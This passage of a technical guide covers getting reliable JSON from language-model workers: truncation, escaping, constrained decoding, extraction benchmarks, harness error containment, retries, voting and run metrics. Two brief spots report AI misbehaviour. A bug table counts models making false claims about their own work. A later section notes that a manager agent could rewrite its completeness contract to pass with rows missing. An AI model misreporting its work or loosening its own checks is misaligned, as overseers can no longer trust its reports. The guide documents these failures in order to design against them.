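Truncation happens because every model call limits how many tokens the model may write, and generation stops at that limit, even in the middle of a word. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only this limit while testing Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced the share of answers cut off from 59% to 0.2% and increased the share of problems the model got right from 52% to 93%. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also use up these tokens. In another run with reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B typically used all 256 tokens on reasoning, leaving none for the answer.

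JSON also reaches the limit sooner than a terser format, because it repeats the field names in every record. In an example from *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), a pizza order takes 33 tokens in JSON and 8 in a compact notation. For very long lists, a builder could have the model write in a compact format and use code to convert it to JSON.

Unescaped characters are a particular risk when a worker copies free text. In JSON, a quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash before it, so the text in the table should read `"She said \"no\""`. Line breaks and backslashes must also be escaped. LaTeX documents, which were part of Rose and colleagues' extraction job, can cause an error that the parser doesn't catch. If the model doesn't double the backslash in `\alpha`, the parser reports an error. But the same mistake in `\beta` parses, because `\b` is the JSON code for a backspace, and the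 harness stores an invisible character followed by "eta".

Other faults look like habits from other kinds of text. Chat models often introduce their answers with a sentence, and JavaScript allows the trailing comma that JSON forbids. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to return a city, a number of days and a temperature unit. It writes `{city:"Paris", days:3, unit:C,}`, which has the right information but breaks the rules of JSON in five places.

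A record with a wrong field name can pass validation, because JSON Schema treats every field as optional unless the schema lists it as required, and allows extra fields by default. A schema that only describes "found" as a whole number would accept a record with "count" instead. Omitted items are even harder to catch. A list without record 8 is still a valid list, so the harness has to compare the identifiers in the output with those in the input.

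### Why one large array is fragile

Suppose each record has a 0.1% chance of containing a syntax slip, and the slips are independent. A file of *n* records then parses with probability

P = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For a single array of 4,096 records, this is about 1.7%. With a separate file for each record, about four files fail and the other 4,092 are fine. Intermediate sizes lose more than one might expect:

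| Records per file | Chance that a file parses | Records lost out of 4,096, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 4 |
| 16 | 98.4% | 65 |
| 64 | 93.8% | 254 |
| 512 | 59.9% | 1,642 |
| 4,096 | 1.7% | 4,028 |

To make the single array parse 95% of the time, the model would have to slip only once in about 80,000 records.

The formula assumes that slips are independent, but real slips probably cluster. For example, a model might slip on 2% of records in one run out of twenty and never in the others. The average rate would still be 0.1%, but the single array would parse 95% of the time. The rate could also rise as the output gets longer, making the array less likely to parse than the formula suggests. The estimate of four bad records in separate files is safer because it depends only on the average rate, not on whether slips are independent.

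### What went wrong in a test of real documents

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, February 2026) tested six leading models of the time on 35 PDF documents. Human annotators had recorded the correct output for each document, 12,867 values in all. Each model received the whole document, a schema and an instruction to return only valid JSON. Of 210 attempts, 107 produced valid output.

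| Documents | Average pages | Schema fields | Levels of nesting | Average array items | Average output tokens | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 3 | 16 | 900 | 40 of 60 |
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 6 | 20 | 3,400 | 27 of 30 |
| Résumés | 3 | 31 | 4 | 44 | 3,200 | 26 of 42 |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 5 | 310 | 25,400 | 14 of 36 |
| Company financial filings | 60 | 369 | 4 | 182 | 24,400 | 0 of 42 |

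Long inputs did little harm. The credit agreements were by far the longest documents, but all 40 attempts by the OpenAI and Google models produced valid output. The other 20 attempts failed because Anthropic's interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. A model can ignore most of a contract, and syntax errors can occur only in the tokens it generates, so the risk of a malformed result grows with the length of the output.

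Deep nesting did little harm either. The sports results had the deepest schema and the highest share of valid outputs, probably because a results table repeats the same structure. The research paper schema had only 16 fields, but one was a list of references that often ran to more than 100 items, and just 39% of the outputs were valid.

The résumés and the sports results needed outputs of about the same length, but the résumés had more than twice as many fields and far fewer valid outputs. This suggests that schema breadth matters separately from output length. But the benchmark has only five schemas, and the financial filings combined the widest schema with a very long output, so it can't show how much breadth and length each contributed to the filings having no valid outputs.

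The paper also gives two very different output sizes for the filings, about 24,400 tokens in one place and about 3,000 in another. The larger figure is more plausible because each filing has about 1,300 values to extract, and 3,000 tokens would leave only about two tokens for each value and its field name.

#### How each model failed

| Model | Valid outputs out of 35 | Empty response | Trailing comma | Truncated | Input rejected as too long |
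|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

None of the 103 failures was due to a wrong field name or type. The OpenAI models failed only by returning nothing. Ferguson and colleagues don't explain why, but the models may have used their whole output allowance on hidden reasoning, as Qwen3-8B did in Verma's test.

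The 31 trailing commas make the models look worse than they were. Twenty came from the financial filings, so nearly half of the 42 attempts on the widest schema failed because of a comma that a more lenient parser would have ignored. Those outputs might have had other faults, but "no valid output" doesn't mean the models found nothing in the filings.

Valid output was often wrong, too. The sports results were valid 90% of the time, but only 12.5% of their fields passed the content check. The scoring was strict here, because many small differences in an athlete's record could make a whole array fail. Across all valid outputs, 73% of fields passed.

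### Newer models and missing records

In July 2026, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published a different benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, which tested 14 systems on 370 documents of 67 types. LlamaExtract came first, but they work for the company that sells it, so its ranking needs some caution. Their results for other companies' models are more useful here.

Complete failures had become less common. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and cheap model, returned a result for 366 of the 370 documents, and the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash for 327. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, returned results for all 370.

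On the 35 documents with schemas of more than 150 fields, Codex scored 90% and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open model answering in a single call, scored 88%. The score is an F1 over the extracted values, and a missing output counts as zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of these documents. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat Ferguson and colleagues' February test, since they used different documents and schemas. But wide schemas no longer make every leading model fail, and the developers have released stronger models since July.

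Single calls still handled long lists poorly. On documents of more than 50 pages, 84% of the values that Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were correct, but it found only 27% of the values it should have. The figures for GPT-5.4 Nano were 71% and 34%. Both models used their providers' structured-output modes, which enforce the format, so their typical failure was a well-formed list that stopped early. On tables of more than 1,000 rows, every model scored below 10% in a single call.

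The coding agents did much better on these huge tables. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 88% with Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex scored 79%. Their instructions told them to write a script for large regular tables, save the result to a file and check that it was valid JSON. Ordinary code then produced most of the output, and code doesn't stop partway through a list or leave out a bracket. The agents were also expensive, averaging 16 cents per page for Claude Code and 28 for Codex, compared with 1 cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

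A script can copy rows out of a regular table, but it can't do the redaction, so the harness has to keep the list and give each record to a model.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents syntax errors. Before the model chooses each token, software rules out every token that would break the format.

The first step is to turn the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. For the shortened redaction record, the grammar might require an opening brace, the field "id", a whole number, a comma, the field "found", another whole number and a closing brace.

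The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it would in ordinary generation. A checker goes through the vocabulary and marks the tokens that could still lead to a complete, acceptable output. This list is the token mask. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one:

P′(token) = P(token) / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other

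Here *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. The software picks a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the output and repeats the process. It allows the token that ends the output only once the text is complete.

Suppose the model has written `{"id": 7, "found": 2` and assigns a probability of 90% to a closing brace, 6% to a comma and 4% to a space. The record has no more fields, so the mask removes the comma, which prevents the trailing-comma error that spoiled 31 outputs in the February test. *Z* is 0.94, and the probability of the closing brace rises to 0.90 / 0.94, or about 96%.

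Constraints sometimes turn a syntax error into a content error. In the earlier example with a missing quotation mark, the model wrote a comma and a line break after "PHONE." without closing the string. The mask allows the comma, which is legal inside a string, but blocks the raw line break, so the model has to continue some other way. The finished record will parse, but its text may end with a stray comma.

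#### Making the check fast and correct

The checker is hard to build because tokens don't match the units of the grammar. As Bhat and colleagues explain, one token may hold the whole word `true`, only `tru`, or several symbols such as `}]`. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each from scratch at every step would take seconds instead of milliseconds, so practical engines do much of this testing in advance.

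These shortcuts have caused mistakes. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier work in which some engines let through invalid output, some blocked valid tokens, and others never finished preparing even a simple grammar. They wrote a machine-checked proof that one algorithm, GreatGramma, allows every valid token and no others under stated conditions. While doing so, they found a bug in its published design that could let an output end partway through a word or symbol.

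Speed is now a minor concern. In Verma's test of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, a JSON constraint reduced output per second by 5% to 21%. Some engines can save time by filling in text that the grammar fully determines, such as a field name, without calling the model for each token.

### What constrained decoding can't prevent

#### Truncation

A mask controls which token comes next, but not how many tokens the model can write. If the model reaches its token limit partway through record 3,000, the array is valid up to that point but never closed. The constraint can make truncation more likely, because the model has to write every required field and can't skip a section when it is running out of space. Model APIs normally return the reason generation stopped, so the harness can check for truncation before parsing the output.

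#### Schemas the engine doesn't support

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests six constrained-decoding systems on almost 10,000 schemas collected from real software. Each cell below gives the share of schemas that a system accepted, then the share for which it also produced valid output.

| | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100%, 90% | 100%, 38% | 100%, 13% |
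| Guidance | 98%, 96% | 79%, 69% | 60%, 41% |
| XGrammar | 100%, 93% | 79%, 52% | 69%, 28% |
| OpenAI | 89%, 89% | 13%, 12% | 9%, 9% |

The first three rows use Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and OpenAI's row uses one of its own models. OpenAI rejected most of the complex schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more schemas but enforced them less reliably. It let through some invalid data in 38 of the 45 categories of schema features in an official test suite, compared with one for Guidance. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, which may have influenced the choice of tests. The percentages are from January 2025 and are a poor guide to what each system supports today.

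The general problem persisted a year later. Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts with the providers' structured-output modes, and the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. Most of the drop came from the résumés, whose schema all three providers rejected. Without these modes, the models had produced 26 valid résumés.

Where a provider accepted the schema, the effect varied. On the research papers, the share of fields that passed rose from 6% to 51% for GPT-5.2 and from 0% to 32% for GPT-5. On the credit agreements, GPT-5's share fell from 87% to 70%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar may compete with attention to the document, but they didn't test this.

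A builder can avoid most of these problems with a small, flat schema for one record. An ordinary schema check on the result is also worthwhile, since an engine may silently ignore a rule it doesn't support.

#### Refusals

A model may decline to process a record, for instance because it contains details of a crime. Normally it would write a sentence explaining this, but a strict schema has no place for one. The explanation may then end up in the "text" field, where it looks like a redacted record, or the model may fill the fields with something harmless. Some providers return refusals separately from the data, and a harness that reads only the data will get an empty response. Adding a field such as "status", which can be set to "refused", lets the model report the refusal.

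#### Valid output with the wrong content

Verma used a function-calling benchmark, where a model chooses a function and supplies its arguments, and measured separately whether calls were valid and whether they were correct. For Qwen3-8B, a schema constraint raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time. The constraint changed nothing for them, and about 45% of their calls were still wrong.

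The gain for Qwen3-8B probably came from calls that had the right content but were malformed. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) also reports that small models become much more accurate when a grammar removes malformed calls. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of values as well as schema compliance, because checking the form alone would miss wrong values.

A schema can require an array to have exactly 4,096 items, but this doesn't ensure they are the right ones. A model that has lost its place could repeat or invent records to reach that number. Giving each worker one record and having the harness supply the "id" prevents this.

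### Do fixed formats harm reasoning?

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether a required format makes models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that strict formats can hinder reasoning but help with classification. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, perhaps because the mode limited the possible answers.

Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines, blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues ran a new test with Kurt's prompts. Llama 3.1 8B solved 80.1% of school mathematics problems without constrained decoding and 81.6% to 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. The JSON had a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, so the model could still work through each problem before answering.

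#### The request and the constraint

A required format can affect a model in two ways. The prompt asks for the format, which may change how the model approaches the problem, and the decoder then blocks tokens that don't fit the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately on mathematics, science and logic problems. For six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6.

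Many of the losses occurred when the format made an answer much shorter or longer than the model's free-form answer. Most structured answers were shorter, which suggests that the models skipped some reasoning steps. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of these three, GPT-5.4 nano, performed far worse when the decoder enforced XML, another data format. It often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

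Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a short proof that the constraint itself can't do harm under certain conditions. Every step divides the probability of an allowed token by *Z*, which is at most 1. If the correct answer is *T* tokens long and the constraint allows all of them, its probability changes from *p* to

p′ = p / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

which is never smaller than *p*. If the correct answer had a probability of 80% and the mask removed 4% at one step, the new probability would be 0.80 / 0.96, or about 83%.

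The proof holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover constraints that change the reasoning. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. In experiments on open models with matched prompts and formats, constrained output was generally at least as accurate as unconstrained output. The most consistent gains came from rules about the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names.

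#### Results that don't fit

*Repair, Not Improvement* reports that, by August 2026, the usual view was that enforcing a format does hardly any more harm than asking for it. Verma's results on 200 school mathematics problems contradict this for one model.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
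| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25 points, but in Geng and colleagues' test it raised the same model's score on the same kind of problems. The model therefore can't be the whole explanation. The tests also differed in their prompts, schemas and engines, and any of these could matter.

Results for Claude Haiku 4.5 also conflict. It lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' test, but *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 89% to 53% when it had to answer in JSON. Fan's demanding prompt required separate fields for the known values, the approach and the checking of each step. When Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 81%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the loss. Much of the rest occurred because the JSON answers were often cut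 off at the output limit.

Truncation doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 34% in the same test, since it did no better with four times the output allowance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored 89% either way. Fan concludes that a format does harm when a problem is close to the limit of what a model can do.

#### Reasoning first, format second

Lee and colleagues agree with Fan that the remedy is to let the model answer freely and put the answer into JSON afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' test, using a second call for the formatting significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Letting the model reason before a single formatted answer brought larger gains on average but worsened results in 11 comparisons. In Fan's test, reasoning first recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

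A second call roughly doubles token use, which adds up over thousands of records. Redaction involves little step-by-step reasoning, so one constrained call per record is probably enough. For a job that needs more judgement, such as deciding whether two contract clauses conflict, a builder could run a hundred records both ways and see whether the second call improves the answers enough to justify the extra tokens.

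## Keeping one bad output from stopping the run

A missing quotation mark in a worker's reply is a model error. If it crashes the whole run, the harness also has a design fault, because a few bad replies among thousands are predictable. MegaAgent's crashes on large JSON files involved both problems. A better model produces fewer bad replies, but only the harness can limit the damage from the rest.

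### From one bad reply to a lost run

A careless harness for the redaction job needs only five lines of Python:

```
results = []
for record in records:
    reply = call_worker(record)
    results.append(json.loads(reply))
save(results)
```

Python's JSON parser, `json.loads`, raises an exception if the reply for record 2,071 doesn't parse. An exception signals that an operation has failed, and it ends each function it passes through until it reaches code that handles it. This program has no such code, so it exits. The 2,070 finished records are lost because they existed only in memory, and the last 2,025 never reach a worker.

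Even when the workers run in parallel, one bad reply can make the harness lose all the good ones. Python's `asyncio.gather`, a common way to wait for many tasks, by default raises the first exception instead of returning the list of results.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a public case from LangChain, a popular agent framework. A user ran one of its chat agents on Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, which replied, "Assistant, how can I help you today?" LangChain's parser searched the reply for markers such as "Action:", found none and raised the error "Could not parse LLM output". The bug report drew 81 comments and got more attention than any other report in the study.

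A bad reply from the orchestrator is more dangerous because every later step depends on it. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._magentic_one._magentic_one_group_chat*, the AutoGen version of Magentic-One raises an error if the Orchestrator's progress ledger lacks a required field or names an invalid next speaker. If the model picks a "Human Analyst" for a team whose only member is a WebSurfer, the run stops unless the developer's code catches the error.

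In *fix(magentic-one): Enhance error handling in orchestrate_step to manage invalid ledger formats*, a proposed change to this code, the contributor r-bit-rry pointed out another problem. A ledger field could hold a number or a true/false value where the code needed a string, and the resulting error would end the loop that processed the ledger.

AutoGen's SelectorGroupChat also uses a model to choose the next speaker, but it is more tolerant of invalid choices. After a fixed number of them, the harness falls back on the previous speaker or the first participant. The run continues, but possibly with the wrong agent, so a builder who copies this approach should log every fallback.

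### What makes frameworks crash

Chen and colleagues examined 255 bugs in LangChain, CrewAI and two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each bug depended on both what the model wrote and how the harness handled it. The table shows how many caused a crash and how many caused a silent error, meaning a wrong result with no warning to the user. The rest caused error messages, loops or hangs.

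| What the model did | Bugs | Crashes | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 2 | 54 |
| Gave a tool unexpected values | 62 | 19 | 9 |
| Broke the required message format | 49 | 21 | 19 |
| Took a valid action that the harness mishandled | 23 | 13 | 1 |
| Made a false claim about its work or surroundings | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Returned nothing | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Overfilled the context window | 11 | 6 | 4 |
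| Used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **255** | **71** | **108** |

Unexpected tool values and broken message formats account for 40 of the 71 crashes. When a model broke the message format, the LangChain harness crashed in 18 of 23 cases, while all seven cases in the Codex harness were silent errors. A builder who only suppresses the exception may therefore replace a crash with an error that is much harder to notice.

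Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, studied 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, including AutoGen, LangChain and CrewAI. Of these bugs, 222 raised an exception. Only 19 of the 409 arose because the framework failed to parse or merge a model's response, so even if all 19 raised exceptions, they would make up less than a tenth of the 222. A harness that catches only JSON errors would miss most of the rest, so a harness should contain any exception that comes from a single worker.

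The same study found that developers added tests to only 47% of their fixes in the layer that includes models and output parsers, compared with 66% for orchestration. A builder can test the parsers without calling a model by feeding them stored bad replies.

Both studies draw on public bug reports, so they can't show how often a typical run crashes. They probably also undercount silent errors, because someone has to notice a bug before reporting it.

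### Containing a failure

A safer harness treats every record as a separate job:

```
for each record without a saved result:
    up to three times:
        ask a worker for the redacted record
        if the reply passes every check, save it and stop trying
    if no reply passed, add the record to the failed list
compare the saved and failed ids with the input ids
```

Any exception inside the inner loop counts as a failed attempt. With one record per worker, a bad reply can spoil only that record.

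#### Checking each reply

When the harness converts a worker's text into data, code should check that the model finished its reply, that the reply parses and that it fits the schema. APWA checks the final output of its full worker agents against a schema before the manager receives it.

Redaction allows a stricter check. A worker should only replace personal data with labels, so the text between the labels must all appear in the original record, in the same order. Ordinary code can test this and would catch a text that stops halfway, a sentence the model rewrote, or a refusal in the "text" field. A phone number that the worker failed to remove would still pass.

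#### Repairing a reply or asking again

Some repairs are safe. If a reply puts "Here is the record:" before valid JSON, code can remove the introduction without changing the data. LangChain's developers made a similar fix when a model kept adding the label "SQLQuery:" to database queries. Code can also delete a trailing comma if it can tell that the comma is outside a string. Deleting every comma followed by a closing brace could alter LaTeX text stored inside a string.

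Other repairs involve guessing, and can silently change the data. Suppose a reply breaks off here:

```
{"id": 7, "found": 1
```

If the output stops after the digit 1, adding a closing brace produces a valid record, but the model might have been about to write 12. If an array breaks off in the middle of record 8, a repair tool might close it after record 7 and return a shorter list without warning. When a closing quotation mark is missing, the tool has to guess where the text ends and may include the next field in it.

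Retrying one record takes only one extra call, so a builder can limit repairs to faults with only one possible correction and retry the rest. The harness should also keep the original reply so that someone can later review what the repair changed.

A retry should usually start with a clean history. In one Gemini CLI session, the tool calls and tool results in the history didn't match, so the model's server rejected the request. Every later prompt failed with the same error, and the user found no way to continue the conversation.

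Sending the error message back to the model can help it correct itself, but it can also start a retry loop. Gemini CLI often does this, and 13 of its 29 bugs with unexpected tool values were retry loops. In one case, the model kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file.

#### How many attempts to allow

At a failure rate of 0.1%, a run of 4,096 calls has a 98.3% chance of at least one failure. If each record gets up to three independent attempts, the chance that all three fail is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The chance that any of the 4,096 records remains unfinished is then about one in 244,000. The retries add only about four calls to the whole run.

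They help less when failures are more common. The table shows the chance that at least one record is still unfinished.

| Chance that an attempt fails | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | nearly 100% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 40% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98.3% |

If 10% of attempts fail, making three attempts per record is no safer than making one attempt with a 0.1% failure rate. On average, about four records would still be missing, so the builder should look for the cause of the failures before adding more attempts.

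The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. A record that is too long for the output limit will be too long every time. If four records always fail and the others never do, the overall failure rate is still about 0.1%, but trying each record up to three times leaves all four unfinished and wastes eight retries. Repeating a request unchanged with the model's randomness turned off may also produce the same bad reply.

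If failures were random at a rate of 0.1%, a run would almost never contain a record that failed three times in a row. A record that does so very probably has a lasting problem and needs to be handled differently, for example with a higher output limit, by another model or by a person.

A limit per record doesn't help much if the template is broken. Each of the 4,096 records would fail three times, using 12,288 calls in total. The harness can prevent this with a second limit, for example by pausing the run when 20 of the last 100 records have failed.

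APWA also allows three attempts per subtask. Rose and colleagues designed its retries for temporary faults such as a lost network connection, which the manager model doesn't need to know about. If all three attempts fail, the manager receives a report and can plan around the failure.

#### Failed items and saved progress

The list of failed records should give each record's "id", the reason for the failure and the last reply. The run can then continue, and the user can see which rows need attention. The harness shouldn't fill the gaps with the original text, because that would put unredacted personal data into the finished table.

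The harness should save each valid result as soon as it arrives. A file with one JSON record per line is enough for a small project, since a damaged line affects only one record. After a crash, the harness reads the file and skips every record that already has a result. It should also store the template version with each result. Otherwise, a builder who changes the template before restarting will get a table that mixes results from the old and new versions.

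APWA keeps its progress in a separate store, which holds the subtask definitions, every attempt and its output, and checkpoints (saved copies of the manager's state). The store also has an event log that the system can add to but not rewrite.

Code that saves and restores progress can have bugs of its own. Zhang and colleagues describe one in AutoGen, which didn't wait for a save to finish, so saved states were out of order. A builder can test for such problems by stopping a small run halfway, restarting it and checking that every record appears exactly once.

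#### Deciding that the run is complete

APWA's output contract is a completeness check that code applies when the manager declares the job done. The manager also sees its progress towards the contract while it works. Rose and colleagues say contracts can prevent a run from ending too early, but they don't report a comparison of runs with and without contracts.

The contract is weak because the manager can rewrite it at any time. A manager with 4,000 finished rows could change the required number from 4,096 to 4,000 and pass. APWA's structural score on the largest redaction job averaged 0.90, so at least one run must have ended with a table of the wrong form. If the harness already has the record count, it can set the required number itself and prevent any model from changing it.

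A table can have the correct 4,096 rows and still contain record 7 twice and be missing record 8. The harness should therefore let the run end only when every input "id" appears exactly once, either in the results or on the failed list. It can then report "4,093 records finished, 3 failed" instead of just "done".

### A million steps without an error

These checks can't catch a wrong answer in the right format. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues dealt with such answers by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the replies (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

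The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero with more.

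Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The prompt contained the rules, a complete strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The model had to return the next move and the new positions, which the harness then put into the next prompt. For each move, the harness followed four steps:

1. Ask the model for a reply.
2. Discard the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
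3. Otherwise, count it as one vote for the answer it gives.
4. Repeat until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.

If a single reply is correct with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the correct answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

For a task with *s* steps, the chance of making no mistakes is P(step)ˢ, where P(step) is the chance of getting one step right. If *p*, the chance that a single reply is correct, is 99.9%, a system that takes one reply per step will almost never complete a million steps without a mistake. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of success to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

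The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step. Putting several moves into one call is much less efficient, because each added move lowers the chance that the whole reply is correct. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only three votes, but one needed 18. In the two wrong replies the paper prints for that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2.

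#### Bad format as a warning sign

The researchers discarded badly formatted replies because they suspected that formatting errors often meant the model had become confused earlier in its reasoning. Long replies were also a sign of confusion. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies.

Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate. The main benefit was that fewer steps had two wrong votes in a row. If errors were independent, two in a row should have occurred on at most one or two steps in the whole puzzle. It happened much more often when the researchers allowed long replies, especially if they also used a parser that repaired bad formatting. They didn't run the whole puzzle with the repairing parser, so that setup might have succeeded too.

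The repairing parser can also lose data. Its published code adds a closing bracket to an unfinished list, so if a reply broke off after the second peg, the parser would return a position with two pegs and raise no error. The strict parser accepts only positions with three pegs and every disk from 1 to 20 appearing exactly once.

A format error is probably weaker evidence that the content is wrong when the output is long. A model that can't write one move in the required format may well be confused, but a stray comma among 1,300 values from a financial filing is little reason to doubt the values.

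#### Where voting may not work

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step has exactly one correct answer, so the harness can count votes by matching identical replies. The prompt includes the strategy, and the steps are all about equally hard. The researchers could also calculate the correct moves in advance and measure the model's error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably a model could carry out a long series of steps.

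In most document work, two good answers can differ. One worker might replace "Dr Maria Lopez" with a single label while another leaves "Dr" in place, and both could be acceptable. Summaries almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model can also make mistakes.

Voting also lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong about an item. Suppose it recognises "Jordan" as a person's name in a record only 40% of the time. With a required lead of three votes, the correct answer wins only 23% of the time. A larger required lead would reduce this further, because voting corrects occasional errors but reinforces those the model makes most of the time.

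The researchers divided the task into steps themselves, whereas an orchestrator usually has to find a good division first. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they let agents divide the problem and vote on the division. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, but these are small tasks with exact answers.

For redaction, voting on every record would take at least 12,288 calls. The puzzle needs that much checking because one wrong move spoils everything after it, but a wrong redaction affects only one row. To use fewer calls, the system can process each record twice and send only the disagreements to further votes or a person. This takes 8,192 calls plus the extra work on disputed records, though it will miss any mistake that both workers make.

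## Scoring a run and finding what broke

Even a carefully built harness will sometimes return a poor table or none at all. Judging such a run, or choosing between two frameworks, requires metrics that distinguish these outcomes. Repairing the run also requires knowing which step went wrong first.

### What to record

An evaluator should start with how each run ended. It may have finished normally, crashed, reached its time or spending limit, or stopped early because an agent declared the job done with work outstanding. Rose and colleagues report a single failure rate, which doesn't distinguish a run that crashed on malformed JSON from one that spent half an hour paging through Gibbon, although the two need different repairs. An early stop may not be counted as a failure, because it can still produce output, such as a table with 1,500 of 4,096 rows.

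| Measure | What to record | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Crashes, timeouts and early stops, each as a share of all runs started | Leaving out runs that crashed at once |
| Structural score | Columns, types, and whether every input "id" appears exactly once | Checking only the number of rows |
| Semantic score | Agreement with the correct answers for every input record | Scoring only the rows that came back |
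| Time | Start to finish, for failed runs too | Averaging only the successful runs |
| Tokens | Input and output separately, for all agents and retries | Counting only the orchestrator |
| Cost | Total spending divided by the number of usable outputs | Quoting the price of one good run |

When a table is incomplete, the semantic score depends on how the missing rows are counted. On 512 records, APWA found 76% of the personal data, and 84% of what it marked was correct, for an F1 score of 0.80 with all categories pooled. Suppose a run redacts 1,500 of 4,096 records equally well and then stops. Its F1 is still 0.80 if only the returned rows are scored. If the personal data in the missing rows is counted as missed, recall falls to 0.28 and F1 to 0.42.

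### Counting the runs that returned nothing

Rose and colleagues' scores leave out failed runs, so they describe how good an output is when there is one. A user about to start a run also needs to allow for getting nothing. The simplest way is to count each failure as zero:

overall score = (1 − failure rate) × average score of the runs with output

The correction lowers Magentic-One's semantic score on the 4,096 records from 0.179 to 0.2 × 0.179, or about 0.036. It can also change which system scores higher.

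| Job and system | Failure rate | Structural score, runs with output | Structural score, all runs | Semantic score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 records, Magentic-One | 80% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 records, APWA | 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| *The Dynasts*, plain call | 60% | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| *The Dynasts*, APWA | 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

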